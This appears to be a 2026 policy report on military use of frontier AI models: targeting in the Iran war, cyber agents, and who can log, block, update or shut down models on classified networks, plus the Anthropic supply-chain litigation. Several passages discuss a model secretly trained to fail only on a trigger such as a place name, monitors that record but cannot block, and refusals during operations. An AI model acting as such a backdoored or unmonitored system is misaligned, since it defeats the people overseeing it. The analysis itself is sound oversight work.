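Michael gave a different account in June, saying that specialists still draw up the target lists "independent of AI" and that AI can help with timing by taking account of the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. Part of the disagreement may come from his wording. He may have meant only the lists of fixed targets, such as air bases, that planners can choose months ahead, and not the mobile launchers that software looks for as they appear. He may also have meant language models and not Maven's image recognition. But if the officials Terrill cites are right that Maven identified targets,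 Michael's statement can't describe the whole campaign.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Officers may have had longer to review each one, since many teams work in parallel and may have approved a lot of the targets before the war, but the pace explains why speed worries observers. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* warns that people "may rely too much on the system", even though officers supposedly review every target before a strike order. To judge whether they do, one would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one, which a count of targets struck doesn't show.

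Cooper, Hawkins and Stanley referred to AI tools or Maven without naming a model, but there is good circumstantial evidence that Claude was involved. Michael has said on the record that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and that Maven later moved off Anthropic's model. On February 27 Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the company's products, according to Fox News (2026), so Claude was probably still the language model in Maven when the war began. When a federal appeals court declined to help Anthropic in April, it referred to the Pentagon's need to secure "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The judges came close to confirming that Claude was used in the war, but the phrase could refer to any supplier's technology.

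The court's phrase, "use in the Iran war", also does not specify what Claude did. It could cover both summarizing intercepted messages for an analyst and ranking sites to bomb, tasks that give the model very different degrees of authority. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that commercial models in classified environments have helped to analyze targets in Iran. News reports based on unnamed sources say Claude was also used, through Palantir's software, in the US operation in Venezuela. The official statements about Iran do not confirm those reports.

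### Cyber operations

Army Cyber Command wants its AI agents to do tasks on their own. It began building them in April 2026 for a handful of roles, including exploitation analysts, and has since mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the agents help to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network" (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). For now, a human checks all their work. The command watches how each agent performs and decides, task by task, what it may do alone.

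A related but more ambitious Army program, Project Griffin, aims to build software that detects intruders on Army networks and responds by itself, within limits that a human operator has set. The Army said in October that it was about to choose two companies to build the part that responds. More autonomy makes sense in cyber defense because an intruder can move faster than a person can approve each countermeasure. But a defensive agent needs the power to cut off accounts and machines, which would do real damage if the agent mistook a legitimate user for an attacker.

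The NSA reportedly uses Mythos to look for exploitable vulnerabilities, which is also cyber work. Pistillo and colleagues, citing Axios and TechCrunch, don't establish whose systems the NSA scans, or whether the model only finds flaws or also tests them by breaking in. A list of flaws is useful to an attacker as well as to a defender who wants to patch them.

Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" in May, while insisting that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Reuters, as carried by Republic World, reported the same day that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had access to a preview of the model. The public evidence for the NSA's use of the model therefore consists of press reporting and a suggestive remark from Michael, and it is thinner than the evidence for AI use in the Iran war.

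### Military versions and training on classified data

Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs. These programs restrict information to a short list of approved people, even among those with the right clearance.

Training models on classified data would be a bigger change. A model can read a classified document without any change to its weights, so the document need not be kept after the session. Training changes the weights, so someone could extract classified information from the model, a risk that already exists for other fine-tuning data.

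MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defense official, reported the plan to train companies' models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, the training would take place in accredited data centers, using a copy of a company's model and classified material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with clearances. Officials intended to test the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder says earlier training contracts covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data. Pistillo and colleagues mention reports of companies fine-tuning models on Pentagon data but don't say the data was classified, so the two accounts may be compatible.

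The Pentagon may not be able to do much of this soon. Mazol said in September that it can't train a model on a classified dataset with computing power from commercial data centers. It wants Congress to fund a program called AI Arsenal, which would include data centers that the government owns and contractors run. The request for fiscal 2027 is close to $30 billion for supercomputers and computing infrastructure generally.

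If the training goes ahead, a developer's safety tests of the version it delivered will become a poorer guide to the model's behavior, because further training can change how it responds, including what it refuses. People with the right clearances would have to test the model again. A model trained on data from several secret programs could also reveal one program's information to someone cleared only for another, so the Pentagon would need either separate models or a reliable way to stop the leaks.

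### How fast approval has become

New suppliers told Reuters that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. Reuters reported this in May, on the day the Pentagon announced agreements with these companies, which benefit from looking ready for classified work. In September, Cameron Stanley said that authorizations to operate a system can still take up to 18 months and that the department was reviewing the process (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

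Anthropic's figure of 18 months and Stanley's figure of under three months may refer to different steps. Anthropic was describing the wait for a company to get its facility clearance, while Stanley was talking about approval for a system to run. A firm that already has cleared staff, or whose model runs in a cloud region that the government has already approved, can skip much of the work. ChatGPT took more than six months to join GenAI.mil, and for unclassified use only. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the delay to security testing. Under three months therefore looks like a fast case rather than the new normal.

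Faster approval can improve safety by letting agencies replace faulty old versions sooner, but it can also mean that officials test less. The reported figures cover only elapsed time, so they don't show whether the time saved came from the wait for review or from the review itself.

### AI and the classification of secrets

In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that will use AI to help decide what information is secret. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) gives details from the memo. The Pentagon is to start a small deployment within six months, using an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, the first rulings on whether and how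 highly to classify a piece of information. Hundreds of designated officials make those rulings today. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models would be involved, so it isn't known whether they will include a frontier model.

There is a reasonable case for automating classification work. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabeling and help allies get information they need. He also warned that a system could make mistakes faster than people, and that an adversary can piece together a secret from several declassified fragments.

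AI makes it easier to piece such information together. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in November. A model with access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment data could work out which units will struggle over the next 60 days, although no single document contains the answer. Broadcom sells security products, but Lee's point holds. A system that classifies documents one at a time would miss what they reveal together.

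The pilot looks like office work, but its output would carry more authority than the reports and travel forms on GenAI.mil, because other people and systems act on a classification label without reconsidering it. A label that is too low can let material reach people who should not see it, and one that is too high may keep it from an ally who needs it. Officials already make both mistakes, but a flaw in a single reference system could repeat them wherever the Pentagon uses the system.

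## Who can see, restrict or stop a model on a classified network

A developer that sells a model over the internet can usually see and block customers' requests, replace the model and close accounts. On a classified network it may lose some or all of these powers, depending on how it delivered the model and what its contract allows. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-documented suppliers, describe nearly opposite arrangements.

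### What Anthropic can do once Claude is installed

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, according to undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens, and requires users to accept a usage policy. In its March ruling, reproduced as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, the court wrote that the safeguards could detect harmful activity "and stop" it, but by August it found only that they "in some instances may intervene". So even on the commercial product, Anthropic doesn't block everything it detects.

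The safeguards on Claude Gov are much weaker. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but it can't block a request or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The court did not establish whether anyone in the government reads them.

The usage policy is looser too. By January 2026 the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a version that permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But the court called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

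Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to search purchased phone-location records for Americans who attended a protest. The model might refuse if its training covers the case. If it answers, the monitor may record a high score on a government system, but the analyst still gets the answer, and Anthropic won't find out unless someone tells it.

The court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed. Anthropic had argued the same in an April filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, covered by Newsday (2026). In that filing, the company said it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

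Looking powerless helped Anthropic in this lawsuit, and the technical facts come from declarations by its own executives. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were well placed to point to a remote connection if one existed. They produced no evidence of one, and the government's lawyers relied on an Anthropic executive's account of how the Pentagon tests models. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence than a company's press statement, though it covers only Anthropic's models.

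### From a feared shutdown to a feared replacement

The Pentagon first justified excluding Anthropic by claiming that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary, gave this warning in a memo of March 2, and in a declaration on March 17 he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would do so. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government also abandoned the claim in the Washington case.

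The remaining fear was that Anthropic would supply a new version it had secretly trained to misbehave. That version would have to pass the tests that the Pentagon and cloud providers run on each new model. The government offered no evidence that the tests would miss the sabotage, but this doesn't mean they would catch it. Comparing a model's answers to realistic prompts with a baseline should expose a general decline in performance, though it could miss a model that fails only when a particular place name appears.

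The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of closed models. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

Training is the one form of influence that lasts after delivery, because the model keeps its trained refusals on the network. The D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that upheld a separate order against Anthropic in September, gave weight to this influence. The majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access after deployment, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon had said people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At a hearing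 in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Training, though, is a blunt way to control a model. Anthropic has to decide before delivery what the model will refuse. After that, it can't see whether the model refuses the right things, and it can't make an exception for one urgent case. Anthropic heard about the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and could help resolve them, but on a classified network a similar fault in the model itself would last until a replacement had passed testing.

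Anthropic's remaining influence depended on people rather than technical controls. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines. He later described this as an "approval role" in operations. But the model was on the Pentagon's network, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the requirement to call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. He did not identify anything the company did to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

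### OpenAI's account of its agreement

OpenAI claims to have kept far more control. It says it hosts its models in the cloud, sends engineers with security clearances, has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and runs and updates the classifiers itself. It also says it supplied no models with their guardrails off and put none on edge devices, computers at the point of use such as one aboard a drone.

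The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

This description of the deal comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present its safeguards favorably. It published the description the day after the agreement, when tech workers were rallying to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo reported by The Information, but he runs a competitor that had just lost the business. No court has tested OpenAI's description or Amodei's criticism in the way that the California court tested Anthropic's claims about Claude Gov.

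Cloud-only hosting probably gives OpenAI some control. Bloomberg notes that a cloud system is easier to command or cut off than software spread across devices in the field. But a classified cloud region can be air-gapped, in which case OpenAI couldn't monitor it over the internet. Someone with a clearance would have to monitor the system from inside and bring in each update. OpenAI's post doesn't specify how updates get in, who approves them, or whether its staff can read prompts.

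OpenAI also argues that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on an edge device. This seems too strong. As Bloomberg points out, cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems, so a model in a data center could choose a target and send it to a weapon over a communications link. A drone that loses its link would need its own software, but many weapons operate with a link.

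In a separate Pentagon contest with a $100 million prize, OpenAI's models were to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. OpenAI said this was consistent with its policies. Because a person gives the order, this can reasonably be called human control. But the model still influences the weapons, since it could send the drones to the wrong place by mistranslating an order.

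Verifying the surveillance red line would be hard even with full access to prompts. Suppose an officer uploads 200 travel records and asks which people made similar trips. A classifier can detect that the request involves tracking people, but it can't determine from the records alone whether they are Americans or whether the officer has legal authority to follow them. Cleared staff could ask, but they would have to rely on the answers.

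If OpenAI's account is right, it can update classifiers on a military system, so it could also make them block requests during an operation. That is close to what Michael feared from Anthropic. Either OpenAI has less control than it claims, or the Pentagon accepts such control from a supplier it trusts. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the government's own case against Anthropic came to depend on trust.

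### What OpenAI's clauses restrict

OpenAI published the clauses it considered relevant, not the whole contract. They are noticeably narrower than the red lines.

The red line on weapons is absolute, but the clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Existing Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department has a lot of say over what is appropriate. Bloomberg observed that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's stated commitment to "human responsibility for the use of force" closely tracks that policy and stops short of Anthropic's prohibition on fully autonomous weapons.

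The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way. It covers decisions that already need human approval under the same authorities, so it adds a contractual duty to follow existing rules but creates no new ones.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. The language added on March 2 improves on this by barring intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," including through personal data that the government buys. Purchased data matters because a model can assemble scattered commercial records into a detailed picture of someone's life, and Anthropic had argued that existing law was not written for this.

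The new language still has gaps:

- It covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could argue that it permits collecting Americans' data incidentally while watching foreigners.
- "U.S. persons" is a legal term that, for individuals, generally means citizens and permanent residents. Foreign students and visitors in the United States would mostly fall outside it.
- OpenAI reported that the department had "affirmed" that agencies like the NSA would not use its services. That promise is not in the two clauses it quoted, though it may be elsewhere in the contract.

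OpenAI also claims that the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive by its January 2023 date, but in a sentence about testing. It names the main surveillance statutes by the years Congress passed them, 1947 and 1978, both of which it has since amended. Elsewhere it requires use "consistent with applicable law", which a government lawyer could read as the law on the day of use.

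OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But it would first have to discover the breach, and Anthropic's experience suggests that government threats could then make it difficult to leave. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, he also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out.

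### Google, SpaceX and open-weight suppliers

Much less is public about Google's and SpaceX's terms. Bloomberg Government reported that by the end of February, SpaceX's AI company, xAI, had a deal to run Grok on the classified cloud. The May agreements with both companies cover "lawful operational use". In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so both companies probably accepted something close to it.

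A company that agrees to allow every lawful use of its model could still control its classifiers, as OpenAI says it does, or it could hand over the model and have no further role. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". This is weak evidence about any one contract, because he was delivering an ultimatum and didn't name the vendors. OpenAI's remark that other labs had reduced their guardrails for national-security work is also weak evidence.

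NVIDIA and Reflection, which also have classified agreements, release open-weight models. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, it can run the model on its own computers without an account or a connection to the developer. It can also train the model further, which may weaken or remove refusals, and copy the result to as many machines as it likes. The developer can publish a better version but has no technical way to recall the old one. A license may forbid some uses, but the developer would have the same trouble as Anthropic in finding out about a breach.

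If NVIDIA or Reflection sells the Pentagon a hosted service or engineering support, it could keep some control over that service, but it would not regain control over the weights. Holding the weights gives the Pentagon independence from its suppliers but also leaves it with nearly all the work of monitoring and repair.

### Who holds each control

The table compares a developer's internal use with three arrangements for customers. The entries for internal use are inferred from the developer's ownership of both the model and the computers. The entries for OpenAI's service come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

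| Control | Developer's internal use | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who logs | The developer, as much as it chooses | Anthropic, unless a contract limits what it keeps | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic can't read | OpenAI says it can verify use; it has not said who keeps the prompts |
| Who blocks | The developer, which can also remove its own filters | Anthropic, through training and safeguards that sometimes intervene | Only the model's trained refusals; the monitor can't block | OpenAI, through training and classifiers it runs |
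| Who updates | The developer | Anthropic | Anthropic trains a replacement; the Pentagon tests it and decides when to install it | OpenAI updates the classifiers; the Pentagon presumably approves new models |
| Who can switch off | The developer | Anthropic or the customer | The Pentagon and the contractors that host it | The Pentagon; OpenAI by ending the service, if it can do so in practice |

Claude Gov is the furthest from internal use in these respects. A developer's engineers can watch an internal model closely and shut it down, whereas Anthropic can do neither on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI's service, as the company describes it, is much closer to a commercial product with extra security. Classification alone doesn't determine who controls a model, because two companies serving the same customer at similar levels of secrecy can have very different powers over their models.

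Palantir or a cloud company may host a model, running the software or hardware it depends on. The host may then be able to see or stop things that the model's developer can't. But its main duty is to keep the service working for its customer, and it may know less than the developer about how the model fails.

### The cost of keeping the developer out

An air gap makes it harder for foreign hackers to get in, and it would make it harder for a misaligned model to send secrets out or copy itself elsewhere. It also addresses Michael's original fear, because Anthropic can't reach the model to shut it off.

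But the same barrier stops Anthropic from noticing misuse or fixing mistakes on its own. Suppose Claude Gov regularly confuses two Iranian units with similar names. On a commercial service, Anthropic could receive complaints, examine examples if its contract allowed, and put a corrected model on its own servers. On the classified network, an analyst has to notice the pattern first. Officials then describe it to Anthropic, perhaps without revealing the documents involved. Anthropic trains a replacement without seeing the original prompts, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it. Until the replacement is ready, analysts keep using the faulty model or do without one.

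The Pentagon could soften this trade-off by letting developers see a model's risk scores without being able to change the model. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, so in principle its cleared employees could have read the scores inside a government facility. They could have spotted a run of suspicious prompts or a common error. The Pentagon might well dislike the idea, because company staff would learn about its operations, and it had already objected when one executive asked about an operation. Reviewers from an independent government office would avoid that problem but might know less about the model.

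A more connected service like OpenAI's makes the opposite trade-off. OpenAI can respond faster to a new kind of misuse, but each update could also introduce a fault or let an attacker in. Quick updates are most useful against misuse and least welcome to a commander who needs the system to behave consistently.

The customer can always stop using a model, though stopping can be slow. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic on February 27, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days from March 5, or until about September 1. According to Mondaq, the deadline later became September 30. A March injunction against part of the government's action may explain some of the delay, but the Pentagon was also fighting a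 war with software that had Claude built into it.

That was a contract dispute, so the Pentagon could safely keep using the model while it arranged a substitute. If the problem had been a dangerous fault in Claude, officials could have cut off access at once, but analysts would have lost a tool they relied on before its replacement was ready.

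## The dispute over "any lawful use" and what the courts decided

On classified networks, Anthropic's main influence over Claude came from its contract terms and the model's training. In 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up the contract terms. The resulting dispute went to two federal courts and is the best legal test so far of whether a developer can act as a check on government use.

### From contract talks to a designation

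In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the undisputed facts in the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

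An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer do anything the law allows, even where the law lags behind the technology. Anthropic argued that this is true of surveillance law.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In January he wrote that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

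On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum, under a heading that contrasted "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would now have gone against his instruction, but there was probably some room left in the wording, since Michael was still trading drafts two months later.

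Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said the technology could not safely and reliably support some uses.

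President Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, apparently before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with the company. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write advertisements.

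The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts, and no US company had publicly received one before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. The Pentagon's analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's post. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

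### The best case on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders need to know a tool will work, and it isn't always clear what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare." Suppose a model helps a ship's crew tell incoming missiles from decoys, and an attack arrives too fast for anyone to approve each interception. A model trained to avoid autonomous weapons might refuse to continue, although few people would object to the crew defending itself.

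Testing the current model only partly answers this worry, because the Pentagon will keep needing new models, and each one will depend on the supplier's choices about training. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

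The dispute is also about who should decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Voters, who can remove a president, have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

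Anthropic's best argument is that none of this required a designation. Its limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and raised no supply-chain concern. The government could have stopped buying Claude, and a Lawfare article argues that ordinary procurement law gave it all the power it needed to do so. The Pentagon replied that this would leave Claude inside products sold by other contractors, which is a real problem because many suppliers had built Claude into their software. But Michael did not raise it in his memo, and existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred.

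Anthropic's claim about technical limits is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows a lot about when its model makes mistakes, and an unreliable model should not choose whom to kill. The objection to surveillance is mostly about what a government should be allowed to do, and Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". As models improve, the objection to weapons may weaken, but the objection to surveillance would get stronger because a better model can watch more people.

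### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so there are two cases. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national-security systems. Congress enacted it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

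The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the Reuters report, an interagency review could extend a FASCSA exclusion to civilian agencies. Lawfare explains that companies challenge FASCSA exclusions directly in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed there on March 9 and sued in California the same day over section 3252 and the February 27 directives.

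### California: an unlawful punishment

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her most important finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

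The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. Lin did not accept this. No one at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the directives came the day after Amodei's public statement. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Meanwhile, officials kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed working with it on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

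Lin also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and found that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of one. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

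Finally, the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin thought this mattered in practice because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access to Claude. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing the terms and saying why, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

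### Washington: a reasonable precaution

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases in wartime, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

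The main holding was that FASCSA does not require malice, so it was enough that Anthropic could make Claude unreliable for the military. According to Steptoe, Hegseth's judgment only had to be reasonable, and the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake.

Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Lin found that Anthropic can't enforce its usage policy on Pentagon systems. The two findings are compatible because the training happens before delivery.

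The evidence that this had caused trouble was fairly thin. The majority cited Claude's refusals at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Anthropic had helped resolve them. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation, probably the one in which an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use. As reported, neither incident involved Claude Gov refusing a military user. Still, a defense secretary can decide that a tool might fail in combat before it has done so.

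On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed. But it found that the speech had not caused the harm, because in its view Hegseth had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, reports that the majority also treated Anthropic's stated concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy as significant. If so, that is in tension with the finding that the company's views played no part.

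The majority also rejected the due-process claim. It found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision, and it cited the urgency of the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, and argued that Congress wrote it to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover a US company that openly builds restrictions into its product. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to repost an ABC News report, quotes her as saying that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the dissent as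 arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Henderson would then have had no reason to dissent on that point.

The majority has a fair textual argument, because "maliciously" appears beside only one of the verbs in FASCSA, and a supplier could extract data or alter a product without meaning harm. Henderson's reading also has support, because lawyers usually interpret a catch-all phrase like "otherwise manipulate" by the words before it, which here mostly describe attacks.

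The bigger problem with the majority's reading is its breadth. Every developer shapes its model's behavior through training, so every developer can "manipulate" a model in this sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or whether a cloud company would become one by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. The secretary would still need reasonable grounds for seeing a security risk, but because courts defer to him on security, that requirement may not exclude much.

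### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit relied on the wording of FASCSA, which differs from that of section 3252. It did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none.

The two rulings conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to a failed negotiation. They differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin considered all of them, including a ban across civilian agencies and a boycott by every military contractor, which are hard to explain as precautions about weapons. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision. But Hegseth's February 27 post announced the designation and the boycott together, so it is hard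 to believe that his anger at Anthropic's public stance influenced only one of them. Lin's account of the motive explains more of the evidence.

For now, Anthropic has lost only the Pentagon's business. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The FASCSA exclusion stands, so contractors may have to report any use of Claude in their Pentagon work and remove it if told to. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order that Steptoe considers necessary to apply the exclusion broadly.

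On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, repeating all of its arguments. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has better odds than most because of the dissent, the conflict with California and the novelty of the questions. The case was still open in mid-November.

### What other developers may conclude

Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national-security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Henderson raised the concern about other suppliers, writing that under the majority's ruling a contractor can agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

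The designation hurt Anthropic's business even before the courts ruled. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they worried about being associated with it. One partner stopped using Claude for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A smaller company might have failed before it could get an injunction. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force.

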